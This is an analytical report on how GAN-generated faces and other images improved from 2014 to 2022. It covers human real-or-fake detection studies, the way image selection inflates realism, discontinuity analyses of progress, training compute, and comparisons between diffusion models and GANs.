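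The style-based generator could therefore handle ImageNet, and the main obstacle was how people had trained it. Discriminators that use a pretrained classifier can lower the FID without improving the pictures equally. To check for this, the team recomputed the distance with a randomly weighted network, and their system still scored far better than BigGAN (7.06 against 75.24). But this solution arrived in 2022. In 2020, StyleGAN2 could make nearly photographic pictures of one subject, while BigGAN covered a thousand subjects less reliably, and no GAN combined the two strengths.

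### Pictures from captions

Text-to-image GANs had an even harder task, because a caption can describe almost any combination of things. *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis*, the 2016 paper that introduced the approach, used a network to turn the caption into a list of numbers and gave the list to both the generator and the discriminator. The discriminator had to reject real photographs with the wrong caption as well as generated images, so the generator could succeed only by making pictures that matched the caption.

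At 64×64 pixels, the method made plausible birds and flowers in roughly the colours the captions specified. The bird and flower collections are narrow, since each photograph usually shows one bird or flower and the captions mostly describe its parts. On COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes, the pictures looked reasonable at a glance but not on closer inspection. In baseball scenes, for example, the players were blobs without clear limbs.

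StackGAN, which came later in 2016, added a second GAN that redrew the 64×64 picture at 256×256 and used the caption again to correct mistakes. Its birds and flowers were sharper and often convincing, but its everyday scenes still tended to contain misshapen objects. A bird caption might describe a red head and a short beak, while a caption for an everyday scene might describe a man on a bench holding a dog, which requires a believable man, bench and dog in the right relation to one another. GANs of the period often failed to draw the individual objects well, so their trouble with everyday scenes came from poor image quality as well as difficulty following the text.

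## When did people stop being able to tell?

People could no longer tell selected generated portraits from photographs once Nvidia released StyleGAN2 in December 2019. In tests from 2020 onwards, people did no better than guessing on its faces, and they often accepted them as real more readily than actual photographs. Results for the original StyleGAN, released a year earlier, depend on the test. Paid evaluators who had passed a qualifying test caught more than 70% of its full-size faces in 2019, but volunteers who had three seconds per picture in 2020 could not tell its faces from photographs.

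### HYPE puts several generators on one scale

Earlier human tests, such as the LAPGAN paper's test with 15 volunteers, differed too much in design for fair comparisons between models. *HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) proposed a standard test with a timed and an untimed version. In both, online workers judge pictures one at a time as real or fake. Half the pictures come from the generator and half from its training photographs.

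In the untimed version, each evaluator judges 100 pictures, knowing that half are fake. The score is the human error rate, the share of all 100 pictures that the evaluator misjudges. Guessing would give about 50%.

The timed version looks for the shortest glimpse at which an evaluator can still tell:

1. Show a picture for half a second, then flash four patterned images for 30 milliseconds each, which stops the evaluator from processing an afterimage.
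2. Ask whether the picture was real, and reveal the right answer.
3. Shorten the exposure by 30 milliseconds if the evaluator keeps answering correctly, and lengthen it by 10 after mistakes. Keep it between 100 milliseconds and one second.
4. Continue for 150 pictures, run three such blocks, and average the most common exposure time in each.

In theory, the exposure settles where the evaluator is right about 75% of the time. A longer time means more convincing pictures.

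Thirty evaluators took each version of the test for each model. To qualify, they had to correctly classify at least 65% of the real pictures and 65% of the generated ones in a trial with several GANs, and they earned two cents for every correct answer. They were therefore probably better at the task than the average person, and had more reason to try. The team generated 5,000 images with each model and drew the test pictures from them at random, so the samples included the generator's failures.

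The table lists the face results by the date of each model. The CelebA images were 64×64 pixels and the FFHQ images 1024×1024.

| Generator | Date | Faces | Truncation | Time needed | Error rate | Fakes judged real | Photographs judged fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEGAN | March 2017 | CelebA | no | about 100 ms | 10.0% | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty | April 2017 | CelebA | no | about 100 ms | 3.8% | 1.7% | 5.9% |
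| Progressive GAN | October 2017 | CelebA | no | 364 ms | 40.3% | 46.2% | 34.4% |
| StyleGAN | December 2018 | CelebA | yes | 439 ms | 50.7% | 62.2% | 39.3% |
| StyleGAN | December 2018 | FFHQ | no | 241 ms | 19.0% | 18.5% | 19.5% |
| StyleGAN | December 2018 | FFHQ | yes | 363 ms | 27.6% | 28.4% | 26.8% |

Evaluators couldn't tell StyleGAN's faces from photographs at 64×64 pixels. They judged 62% of the fakes and 61% of the photographs to be real. Both figures are above 50% because the evaluators leaned towards answering "real".

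Full-size faces were much easier to spot as fake. A 1024×1024 picture has 256 times as many pixels as a 64×64 one, so it has far more places for a fault to show. The two scores also come from different face collections, so resolution may not explain the whole gap between 50.7% and 27.6%. But small pictures clearly make a generator look better than it is, and none of the scores for the 2017 models come from full-size faces.

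Truncation, the sampling of faces near the average, probably exaggerates the last step on CelebA, because StyleGAN used it there and the older models did not. On FFHQ, truncation raised the error rate by 8.6 points. If it had the same effect at 64×64, StyleGAN would have scored about 42% without it, barely above Progressive GAN. This is a rough guess, since nobody reported the untruncated score.

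The two versions of the test rank the models in the same order, but their results for StyleGAN on CelebA are hard to reconcile. The timed score suggests that evaluators could tell fakes from photographs after 0.44 seconds, yet other evaluators with unlimited time did no better than guessing. The first group may have learned what to look for, because they got feedback after each of 450 pictures. The exposure times are probably more useful for ranking models than for measuring how long people need to spot a fake.

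Zhou and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.03) between the error rate and the FID across the six rows of the table, where −1 would mean perfect agreement. This is largely because of one row, the truncated StyleGAN faces on CelebA, which fooled people most but had by far the worst FID (131.7), presumably in part because truncation reduces variety. Without that row, the correlation is −0.8. The result is therefore better evidence that the FID is unreliable for truncated samples than that it is useless for faces. The paper also lists identical KID and precision values for the same four GANs on CelebA and CIFAR-10, which looks like a copying error and makes its findings about those two scores less reliable.

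The team also tested BigGAN on five ImageNet categories at 128×128 pixels, a size at which generated images look more convincing. With truncation, evaluators mistook generated images for photographs, or the reverse, 19.9% of the time for Samoyed dogs, 18.4% for lemons, 17.4% for libraries, 7.3% for French horns and 1.9% for baseball players. Untruncated samples gave similar results.

### Three generations of faces in three seconds

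Lago, Pasquini and colleagues (2021), in *More Real than Real*, compared Progressive GAN, StyleGAN and StyleGAN2 between July and November 2020. Their final sample was 600 volunteers, mostly young Europeans, recruited through personal and professional contacts. Each volunteer saw 30 faces and rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that each one was synthetic. Fifteen were FFHQ photographs, and five came from each generator. Every face appeared at 10×10 centimetres for three seconds, although volunteers could take longer to answer.

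The volunteers recognised about 80% of Progressive GAN's faces as synthetic but only 26% of StyleGAN2's. They judged 68% of StyleGAN2's faces to be real, compared with 52% of the photographs. Every StyleGAN2 face in the test looked real to at least 40% of the people who rated it, while some of the photographs looked real to almost nobody.

Because some people answer "real" more often than others whatever they are looking at, psychologists often use a measure called d′, which separates this tendency from the ability to tell:

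d′ = z(share of fakes called fake) − z(share of photographs called fake)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Someone who labels 70% of the fakes and 30% of the photographs as fake scores about 0.52 − (−0.52), or roughly 1. Someone who labels both as fake equally often scores 0. A negative score means the person can tell the two groups apart but labels them backwards. In this study, d′ was 1.32 for Progressive GAN, 0.02 for StyleGAN and −0.68 for StyleGAN2.

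The d′ of zero for StyleGAN conflicts with HYPE's results. Applying the same formula to HYPE's overall rates for full-size faces gives a d′ of about 1.8 without truncation and 1.2 with it. Both studies used StyleGAN and photographs from FFHQ, so the difference must come mostly from the participants, the viewing conditions and the choice of pictures.

Several differences from HYPE probably each made the volunteers' task harder. HYPE's evaluators had passed a test, earned money for accuracy and could study each face as long as they wanted, while the volunteers saw a small image for three seconds. The image was 10 centimetres across, or roughly 380 pixels on an ordinary monitor, so a 1024×1024 portrait would lose about six sevenths of its pixels. The team also chose only Caucasian faces that looked about 20 to 50 years old, which excluded children, older people and most of the variety in FFHQ.

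Lago and colleagues don't mention removing faulty images. They note mismatched eyes in Progressive GAN's pictures and visible blobs in StyleGAN's, so typical faults of the two older generators seem to have remained. The study tested all three generators under the same conditions, so their ranking is more reliable than their individual scores.

About a fifth of the volunteers described how they had decided. Among those who were right at least 70% of the time, 67% mentioned the background and 47% the hair. Among those who were right 50% of the time or less, the figures were 14% and 13%, and most had concentrated on the face. These are only self-reports, but they suggest the face had become the most convincing part of the picture.

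### Matched pairs and a little training

The best-known result comes from the psychologist Sophie Nightingale and the image-forensics researcher Hany Farid, who published three experiments on StyleGAN2 in 2022. They generated 400 faces of varied age, gender and race, and matched each with a similar photograph from FFHQ. In the first experiment, 315 people online each judged 128 of the 800 pictures. Farid reports in *How realistic are AI-generated faces?* that their average accuracy was 48.2%.

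Another 219 people received a short lesson on typical faults beforehand and learned after each face whether they had been right. Their accuracy was only 59.0%, though this means some faults remained visible to people who knew what to look for. Farid lists mismatched earrings or glasses and physically impossible backgrounds among the remaining clues, but points out that people mostly look at the eyes and mouth.

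In the third experiment, 223 people rated the trustworthiness of the faces from 1 to 7. Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces* reports that the average rating was 7.7% higher for the synthetic faces. Smiles don't explain the difference, because 65.5% of the real faces were smiling and only 58.8% of the synthetic ones. The researchers suggest that the synthetic faces were closer to an average face, which people tend to trust. These ratings don't measure photorealism, since an obviously artificial portrait could also look trustworthy. But the idea that the synthetic faces are unusually average turned out to help explain why people take them for photographs.

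### Faces judged more real than photographs

Overall accuracy was 48%, but there was a large difference by race. *AI Hyperrealism* (Miller, Steward and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the data from the first experiment and calculated how often people judged each group of faces to be human.

| Faces | StyleGAN2 faces judged human | Photographs judged human |
|---|---|---|
| White, first experiment by Nightingale and Farid | 69.5% | 52.2% |
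| Non-White, same experiment | 50.5% | 51.3% |
| White, new experiment by Miller and colleagues | 65.9% | 51.1% |

People were guessing on non-White faces and did worse than guessing on White faces, with a d′ of −0.59. White faces were a quarter of the original 800, so the much stronger result for them barely affected the average.

The new experiment had 124 participants, all White adults living in the United States. They judged the same White faces and photographs with no time limit, after resizing their screens so that each face covered 12 degrees of their field of view. At the recommended distance of 50 centimetres, this makes each picture about 10.5 centimetres wide, nearly the same as in the test with three-second exposures. So people made the mistake even with unlimited time, at least when the pictures were small.

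Four of the five faces people most often judged human came from StyleGAN2, and four of the five they most often judged artificial were photographs. People who made the most errors on generated faces also tended to be the most confident. The best participant got 80% right.

Miller and colleagues attribute the racial difference to the training data. About 69% of the faces used to train StyleGAN2 were White. The researchers argue that the model learned the statistical regularities of White faces especially well and reproduced them too closely, which made its White faces look unusually typical.

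To test part of this idea, they asked 610 other people to rate the White faces and photographs on 14 attributes, without mentioning AI. These people rated the generated faces as more average, more familiar, more attractive and less memorable. The generated faces also seemed better proportioned, which misled people most because they took good proportions as a sign of a real face.

This is good evidence about why people misjudged White faces, but it only indirectly supports the link to training data. The raters saw no non-White faces, so the experiment can't show that those faces were less average. A direct test would be to train one generator on equal numbers of faces from each group and see whether the difference disappears. Miller and colleagues propose work of this kind. They could already rule out two simpler explanations, because the original study had applied the same screening to all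 races, and White and non-White participants had responded similarly to White faces.

The ratings also show that StyleGAN2's faces could be distinguished from photographs. A simple machine-learning model given only the 14 average ratings sorted 188 of the 200 pictures correctly. People could perceive the relevant differences but drew the wrong conclusions from them. Software that examines the pixels also does well. *GAN-generated Faces Detection* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) lists several detectors that were at least 95% accurate on test sets with StyleGAN2 faces, and describes irregular pupils as a fault shared by all GANs known up to that point.

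GAN portraits may be unusual in looking more real than photographs, since *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* found no such effect with faces from a diffusion model. The effect also differs from perfect photorealism, because a generator that exactly matched the range of real faces would give people no reason to judge its portraits real more often than photographs.

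### Super-recognizers and five minutes of training

Psychologists use the term super-recognizers for people who score exceptionally well on several tests of remembering and matching faces. *Too good to be true*, by Dunn, White and colleagues, found that in a test using StyleGAN2 faces, 36 super-recognizers outperformed a typical group by 15% and a more motivated and capable group by 7%. Neuroscience News' *Uncanny Average*, which reports on research from UNSW in Australia, says that super-recognizers struggled almost as much as everyone else. Both descriptions can be fair if super-recognizers have a real advantage but still make many errors.

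*Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested larger groups on faces from StyleGAN3, StyleGAN2's successor. The study used 80 generated faces and 80 FFHQ photographs at 1024×1024 pixels, and participants had to use a laptop or desktop computer. In one experiment, people had ten seconds to judge whether a single face was real. In the other, they had to pick the fake from a generated face and a photograph shown side by side.

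Separate groups did the same tasks after about five minutes of training, in which they saw faults such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, and got feedback on a few practice faces.

| Group | d′ on single faces, untrained | d′ on single faces, trained | Correct on pairs, untrained | Correct on pairs, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognizers | 0.02 | 0.74 | 54% | 64% |
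| Paid online participants | −0.49 | −0.07 | 42% | 48% |
| Volunteers with typical face skills | −0.47 | not tested | 42% | not tested |

When participants had to find the fake in a pair of one photograph and one generated face, a general tendency to answer "real" couldn't affect the result. Ordinary participants still picked the photograph as the fake 58% of the time. Training only brought them up to about chance, whereas trained super-recognizers did clearly better than chance.

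Training helped the two groups by similar amounts. Gray and colleagues had reasoned that training would help super-recognizers less if they were already spotting rendering faults, so the researchers concluded that super-recognizers rely on other cues. One weakness is that 27 of the 90 super-recognizers in the untrained single-face test failed the attention checks and were excluded from the analysis, compared with seven of 83 in the trained version. This seems unlikely to explain the super-recognizers' whole advantage, which also appeared when participants judged pairs of faces, a test in which few super-recognizers failed the checks.

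Super-recognizers are rare, and the benefit of training may not last, because a lesson about middle teeth helps only while generators still get them wrong. But five years after StyleGAN2, a short lesson could still improve people's judgement of faces made by its successor, so the portraits still had detectable flaws.

### How selection makes faces look more realistic

These studies chose their pictures in very different ways, and the tests that people found hardest mostly used selected faces.

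| Study | Generator | Choice of generated faces | Size and time | Screening for faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | BEGAN to StyleGAN | random, from 5,000 per model | 64×64 or 1024×1024 pixels; timed and untimed | none |
| Lago and colleagues | Progressive GAN to StyleGAN2 | Caucasian, about 20–50 years old | 10×10 cm; 3 seconds | none described |
| Nightingale and Farid | StyleGAN2 | varied age, gender and race | participants' own screens | yes |
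| Miller and colleagues | StyleGAN2 | White faces from the set above | about 10.5 cm wide; no limit | yes |
| Gray and colleagues | StyleGAN3 | by hand, one person, mostly frontal | 1024×1024 pixels; 10 seconds | no hats, glasses or hands over the face |

Suppose that 70% of a generator's faces look good, and people judge 60% of those to be real. The other 30% have visible faults, and people judge only 10% of those to be real. People would then judge 45% of a random sample to be real (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%). If a researcher removes the faulty faces first, the figure rises to 60%, although the generator hasn't changed.

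Picking a single portrait exaggerates a generator's realism much more. A generator that makes only one convincing face in ten has about a 96% chance of producing at least one convincing face in a batch of 30. A striking portrait in a news article or paper therefore shows what the generator can do at its best, but very little about how often it does so.

The choice of photographs also affects the results. Nightingale and Farid chose real faces without busy backgrounds or other people in the scene, and Gray and colleagues excluded hats and glasses from the photographs too. This is sensible, because GANs draw such things badly, so a second person in the background would show that a photograph was real. But it also removes evidence that people could use outside the laboratory. Backgrounds alone can change the result. According to Miller and colleagues, *A Study of the Human Perception of Synthetic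 Faces* (2021) found that StyleGAN2 faces and photographs became indistinguishable once their backgrounds were removed.

Miller and colleagues defend the screening by arguing that people who use fake portraits, for fraud or for research, also discard the bad ones. That is a good reason to screen when testing whether a fake profile picture will fool someone. But a random sample is a better test of how good the generator had become, and of these studies only HYPE used one for faces. HYPE came out months before StyleGAN2, so the claim that people couldn't tell StyleGAN2's faces from photographs applies mainly to selected portraits at modest sizes. People would probably have made fewer errors on a random sample of full-size images, though the error rate might still have been high because StyleGAN2 had fixed some of the faults that exposed StyleGAN.

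Researchers have since found simple ways to avoid the problem. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, a study of generated evidence photographs (not faces), Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) made one image per prompt with each generator, which left no batch to choose from.

Portraits that are convincing individually can still be recognized as generated when they are compared. When Farid averaged eight generated faces into one picture, the eyes lined up, because StyleGAN's training photographs are aligned. Someone comparing a few dozen suspicious accounts may notice this alignment, which cannot be seen in a single profile picture.

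## How smooth was the rise when it is measured?

Generated faces improved unevenly in 2017 and then fairly steadily until the end of 2019. During 2017, the faces became much larger, and people mistook small ones for photographs far more often. There are too few measurements from before 2017 to show how steady the earlier progress was.

### Goodfellow's five faces

On 15 January 2019, Ian Goodfellow posted a row of five faces with the caption "4.5 years of GAN progress on face generation". Mathpix's *Generative Adversarial Networks* reproduces the text of the post, which links to five papers:

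- the original GAN paper (June 2014)
- DCGAN (November 2015)
- CoGAN (June 2016)
- Progressive GAN (October 2017)
- StyleGAN (December 2018)

The caption's time span is correct, since the papers span 54 months. But the row is weak evidence that progress was smooth. Its pictures are evenly spaced, while the gaps between neighbouring papers range from seven to 17 months. The row also leaves out BEGAN and Marchesi's megapixel faces, both from the first half of 2017, so it goes straight from CoGAN's 128×128 faces to Progressive GAN's 1024×1024 ones.

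Goodfellow chose the papers in hindsight. Almost any field that has improved will yield five pictures that get steadily better, because whoever picks them can leave out the failures and periods without progress.

One picture per paper also can't show how often a generator made faces that good, and the papers chose their pictures in different ways. Goodfellow and colleagues printed random draws in 2014. The Progressive GAN paper printed selected portraits, and the StyleGAN paper printed an unselected batch made with truncation. If the row's faces came from those pages, the first is typical and the last two are probably better than typical, which would exaggerate the improvement.

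Better training photographs also account for some of the visible change. The 2014 faces were grey because the Toronto photographs were grey. Karras and colleagues note that some of Progressive GAN's 128×128 faces are jagged or blurred because the generator learned to copy those flaws from the CelebA photographs.

The row also covers only narrow generators. According to a March 2019 summary of the paper by Brock and colleagues, a GAN of this kind learns to make only faces. The summary shows the row beside another of Goodfellow's figures, which covers two years of progress on generators that draw many kinds of object.

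### Three measures side by side

The table combines the size of each system's best faces, the FID on FFHQ, and the human error rate on 64×64 CelebA faces. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Date | System | Face size, pixels per side | FID on FFHQ | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | Original GAN | probably 48 | – | – |
| November 2015 | DCGAN | probably 64 | – | – |
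| June 2016 | CoGAN | 128 | – | – |
| March 2017 | BEGAN | 128 | – | 10.0% |
| April 2017 | Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty | – | – | 3.8% |
| June 2017 | Marchesi's DCGAN | 1024 | – | – |
| October 2017 | Progressive GAN | 1024 | 8.04 | 40.3% |
| December 2018 | StyleGAN | 1024 | 4.40 | 50.7% (truncated) |
| December 2019 | StyleGAN2 | 1024 | 2.84 | – |

Only Progressive GAN and StyleGAN have a figure in every column. The FID column begins in October 2017, when the size column has already stopped rising.

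### Jumps in years of past progress

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, has a method for deciding whether an advance was unusually sudden. It expresses the advance as the number of years it would have taken at the earlier rate. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the calculation works as follows:

1. Collect the best values of a measure over time, and decide whether the trend before the advance was linear or exponential.
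2. Work out the average rate of progress between the last point before the advance and some earlier point.
3. Divide the size of the advance by that rate, which gives years of past progress.
4. Subtract the years that actually went by since the last point.

Suppose a measure has been rising by two units a year and stands at 600. Five years later, a new invention takes it to 800. That gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but it took only five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

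AI Impacts calls an advance a moderate discontinuity if it equals at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and a large one if it equals at least 100. The method needs at least two earlier points to calculate that rate. If a researcher also judges that the advance clearly departs from an established trend, the group calls the discontinuity "robust". A surprising new point is weak evidence of a discontinuity when the earlier points are sparse or irregular.

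AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) found discontinuities of ten years or more in 20 of 38 technological trends, and 12 of the trends had one that was both large and robust. The group looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so the share among all trends is probably lower. AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, was not a discontinuity of ten years or more when compared with the previous two years of results.

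### The 2017 jump in resolution

If BEGAN is the last point before the jump, generated faces grew from 48 to 128 pixels per side between June 2014 and March 2017, or about 1.4 doublings in 2.75 years. At that rate, the next three doublings, from 128 to 1024, would have taken 5.8 years. They took seven months, a discontinuity that put resolution about 5.2 years ahead of the earlier trend.

But faces had already reached 128 pixels in June 2016, when Liu and Tuzel published CoGAN. The earlier rate was therefore faster, and at that rate the three doublings equal only 4.2 years of progress. Subtracting the 16 months between CoGAN and Progressive GAN reduces the discontinuity to 2.9 years.

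The result depends on which systems count and on the assumed shape of the trend:

| Last earlier point | First 1024-pixel faces | Assumed trend | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEGAN, 128 pixels | Progressive GAN | exponential | 5.2 years |
| CoGAN, 128 pixels | Marchesi | exponential | 3.2 years |
| CoGAN, 128 pixels | Progressive GAN | exponential | 2.9 years |
| BEGAN, 256 pixels | Progressive GAN | exponential | 1.7 years |
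| CoGAN, 128 pixels | Progressive GAN | linear in pixels per side | 21 years |
| CoGAN, 128 pixels | Progressive GAN | linear in total pixels | 145 years |

The fourth row counts BEGAN's less sharp 256×256 faces.

An exponential trend seems the right choice here, because AI Impacts prefers one when a curve bends upwards or the case is ambiguous, and the image sizes before 2017 bend upwards. It also gives the same answer whether we count pixels per side or total pixels, while a linear trend gives 21 years or 145 depending on the measure. By the exponential trend, the jump equalled roughly two to five years of earlier progress, well below the ten-year threshold.

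The discontinuity would also fail the robustness test, because three early points hardly establish a trend. CoGAN's step from 64 to 128 pixels, seven months after DCGAN, counts as a 2.8-year discontinuity by the same method.

But staying below the threshold is weak evidence of smooth progress. For a ten-year discontinuity in October 2017, Progressive GAN would have needed to make faces about 33,000 pixels wide, or more than a billion pixels in total. A field that doubles its output every year and a half can advance very abruptly without reaching ten years on this scale. AlexNet's result has a similar weakness because it also rests on a short and fast-moving record.

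Marchesi's faces barely change the size of the jump, though they mean that Nvidia was not the first to reach 1024 pixels.

After 2017, resolution stopped increasing. StyleGAN and StyleGAN2 both made 1024×1024 faces, the size of the photographs in FFHQ. At the 2014 to 2016 growth rate, faces would not have reached that size until around September 2020, so the pause gradually brought resolution back to the earlier trend. Someone who compared only 2014, 2016 and 2020 might well conclude that resolution had grown at a constant rate.

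### A steady fall in FID after 2017

The FID on FFHQ fell by 45% in the 14 months between Progressive GAN and StyleGAN, or about 40% a year, and by 35% in the 12 months between StyleGAN and StyleGAN2. By AI Impacts' method, StyleGAN2 represented 0.85 years of progress in one year, slightly behind an exponential trend. A linear trend would make little sense, because it would have reached a perfect score of zero by about May 2020.

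This is the smoothest of the three series, but it has only three points, all from Nvidia. The first point is for a 2017 design that the StyleGAN team trained on FFHQ in 2018, because the dataset didn't exist in 2017.

The even pace depends on starting from the 2017 design's original FID of 8.04. Later retuning improved that score to 5.25. Measured from 5.25, the FID falls by only 14% a year until StyleGAN, and StyleGAN2 then brings nearly three years' worth of progress at that rate in one year. The 8.04 seems the fairer figure for what people could do in 2017, because the better settings came later.

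CelebA-HQ allows a partial check. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* reports a fall in FID on this collection from 7.79 to 5.17, or about 30% a year. The fall is 26% a year if measured from the 7.30 that the Progressive GAN paper originally reported. FID fell substantially on both collections, but 35–40% a year may be too high as a general rate.

The FFHQ scores also don't cover the period before October 2017. On 64×64 CelebA faces, Zhou and colleagues measured an FID of 67.7 for BEGAN, 43.6 for the Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty and 2.5 for Progressive GAN. The FID fell more than seventeenfold between the last two, which came out six months apart.

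That drop is probably exaggerated. Heusel and colleagues had measured an FID of 12.5 on CelebA for DCGAN, an older design that should have been no better than the Wasserstein one. Scores from different teams are only loosely comparable, but the gap suggests that Zhou and colleagues' versions of the early 2017 generators were worse than they needed to be. Starting from 12.5 in November 2015, the FID would have fallen by a little under 60% a year until Progressive GAN. That decline is faster than the later rate but much less abrupt than the drop Zhou and colleagues' scores show.

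In *Open Questions about Generative Adversarial Networks*, Odena (2019) wrote that practical improvements were arriving almost too quickly to follow. Odena also noted widespread disagreement about how to evaluate GANs and described the existing benchmarks as somewhat saturated.

### The jump in human error

The human error rate rose by 30 points in the seven months between BEGAN and Progressive GAN, and by ten points in the 14 months between Progressive GAN and StyleGAN. Chance doesn't explain the difference between the two rises. The 95% confidence intervals for the error rate are 7.2–13.3% for BEGAN, 38.5–42.0% for Progressive GAN and 48.2–53.1% for StyleGAN.

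Some levelling off was inevitable, because people who are guessing get about half the pictures wrong. Sensitivity (d′), which measures how well people can tell fakes from photographs, doesn't have this limit. Calculated from the overall rates, it is about 2.6 for BEGAN, 0.5 for Progressive GAN and zero for StyleGAN, so most of the change still falls in 2017.

AI Impacts' method can't give a reliable figure for this jump. The only two earlier points are a month apart, and the later one is lower, so they give no rate of past progress. If we assume that evaluators would have misjudged 0% of pictures in June 2014 and that the rate then rose in a straight line to BEGAN's 10%, the jump equals 7.7 years of earlier progress. If we start from 5% instead, it equals 16 years. The jump might pass the ten-year threshold, but that depends on a guess about faces that nobody tested in this way.

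There are also reasons to think the best faces improved less suddenly than these error rates imply. If the early 2017 generators in the test were poor versions, as their FIDs suggest, better versions would have fooled more people. Karras and colleagues claimed only that their own fully trained 128×128 images were at least comparable to the best published results. They were far more confident about the megapixel portraits.

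More results are available for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of objects, and Progressive GAN's lead there was moderate. The best inception score (a measure of how recognisable and varied the images are) for generators without class labels was 6.86 in 2016 and reached 7.90 by September 2017. In October, Progressive GAN averaged 8.56 over ten training runs, and its best run scored 8.80. That gain is perhaps a year of progress at the earlier rate. CIFAR-10 contains no faces, so this is only indirect evidence, but it counts against a huge improvement in GANs generally.

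From October 2017 on, progress looks more even. In the test by Lago and colleagues, d′ fell by about 1.1 a year between Progressive GAN and StyleGAN and by 0.7 a year between StyleGAN and StyleGAN2.

Error rates levelled off near 50% only for very small pictures. On full-size faces, StyleGAN's error rate was below 30% even with truncation, so it still had plenty of room to improve at the end of 2018. Zhou and colleagues tested no other generator at that size, so their results can't show whether the rise was smooth for the portraits that made GANs famous.

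### How much was due to computing power?

A steady increase in computing power could produce steady progress without many new ideas. The final training runs took about 32 GPU-days (one graphics processor running for one day) for Progressive GAN, 56 for StyleGAN and 72 for StyleGAN2, all on the same type of processor. The energy use reported in the StyleGAN2 paper implies about 84 GPU-days instead of 72.

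The amount of computing therefore a little more than doubled in just over two years. That increase is modest, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the extra computing.

Most of the gain from StyleGAN to StyleGAN2 seems to have come from better design. When Karras and colleagues enlarged the original StyleGAN in the same way as StyleGAN2, its FID fell from 4.40 to 3.98, while StyleGAN2 reached 2.84. Size alone therefore accounts for roughly a quarter of the improvement.

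The version of StyleGAN2 before its networks were enlarged is even stronger evidence. It trained on 61 images per second, compared with 37 for StyleGAN on the same machine, so training on 25 million images takes about 4.7 days instead of 7.8. It reached an FID of 3.31, better than StyleGAN's, in about 40% less time. Part of the saving came from more efficient code, so a GPU-day also covered more training in 2019 than in 2017.

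Extra computing may have mattered more between Progressive GAN and StyleGAN, when the length of training more than doubled, but the published results don't isolate its effect.

Longer training made faces more convincing, but with diminishing returns. Zhou and colleagues tested StyleGAN at three stages of training, apparently on the 64×64 faces. The human error rate was 29.5% after 4,000 epochs (their unit of training), 45.9% after 9,000 and 50.3% after 25,000.

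The cause of the 2017 jump is harder to identify. Progressive GAN used at least three times as much computing as BEGAN, but its faces had 64 times as many pixels. Without gradual growing, the megapixel run would have needed roughly 170 GPU-days. Nvidia could have run that, but the faces might not have been good.

These comparisons cover only the final training runs, and StyleGAN2's final run used less than 1% of the project's total computing. The two earlier papers don't report totals for their projects. If Nvidia was also running many more experiments each year, the extra computing power may have helped researchers find better designs, and so contributed more to the steady progress after 2017 than the final runs suggest.

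## What did the image generators of 2021 and 2022 add?

Diffusion models trained on the same photographs of faces as GANs produced faces no more convincing than those of the better GANs. For bedrooms and ImageNet's thousand categories, their images were clearly more convincing than those of GANs, even without a text prompt. The idea that the 2022 leap was mainly about breadth therefore fits portraits well but is too strong for most other subjects.

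### Automated scores on the same photographs

Two papers from 2021 allow a comparison of image generators on the same subject. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, trained a diffusion model called ADM on single LSUN categories. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, used faces, bedrooms and churches to train the design that later became Stable Diffusion. None of these versions took text prompts. The table gives the FIDs that the two papers list at 256×256 pixels.

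| Subject | StyleGAN or StyleGAN2 | Projected GAN (2021) | ADM (May 2021) | Latent diffusion (December 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (FFHQ) | 4.16 (StyleGAN) | 3.08 | – | 4.98 |
| Bedrooms | 2.35 (StyleGAN) | 1.52 | 1.90 | 2.95 |
| Churches | 3.86 (StyleGAN2) | 1.59 | – | 4.02 |
| Horses | 3.84 (StyleGAN2) | – | 2.57 | – |
| Cats | 7.25 (StyleGAN2) | – | 5.57 | – |

ADM beat StyleGAN2's FID, where lower is better, by 33% on horses and 23% on cats. Latent diffusion scored slightly worse than the older GANs on all three of its subjects. Rombach and colleagues list no StyleGAN2 score for faces, but Huang and colleagues put it at 3.78 for the same dataset and image size, which is also better than latent diffusion's 4.98. Latent diffusion set a record FID of 5.11 on CelebA-HQ, but the GAN it beat there was Progressive GAN from 2017.

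The diffusion models had a more consistent advantage in variety. ADM's recall was 0.55 on horses and 0.52 on cats, compared with 0.48 and 0.43 for StyleGAN2. Dhariwal and Nichol described their ImageNet images as similar in perceptual quality to BigGAN's, with better coverage of the real photographs.

Projected GAN, whose discriminator uses a network pretrained on ImageNet, has the lowest scores in the table. A related GAN still held the bedroom record in October 2022, according to *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes* (2022). By FID alone, GANs were still ahead on bedrooms two months after the public release of Stable Diffusion.

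### People judge the same generators

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, had 1,036 paid participants judge whether images were real or generated. The study covered 41 generators, with at least 25 people testing each one and each person testing only one. After 40 practice images, participants judged 100 generated images and 100 training photographs in random order, with no time limit, and learned the right answer after each one.

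The team drew the generated images at random and used no truncation for the GANs. The results therefore represent typical images much better than most tests of GAN portraits, which used selected faces. The table shows some of the results, with FIDs that the team computed from its own samples.

| Dataset | Generator | Type | FID | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (FFHQ) | StyleGAN2-ADA | GAN | 5.30 | 21.5% |
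| | Projected GAN | GAN | 3.46 | 12.0% |
| | InsGen | GAN | 3.46 | 25.5% |
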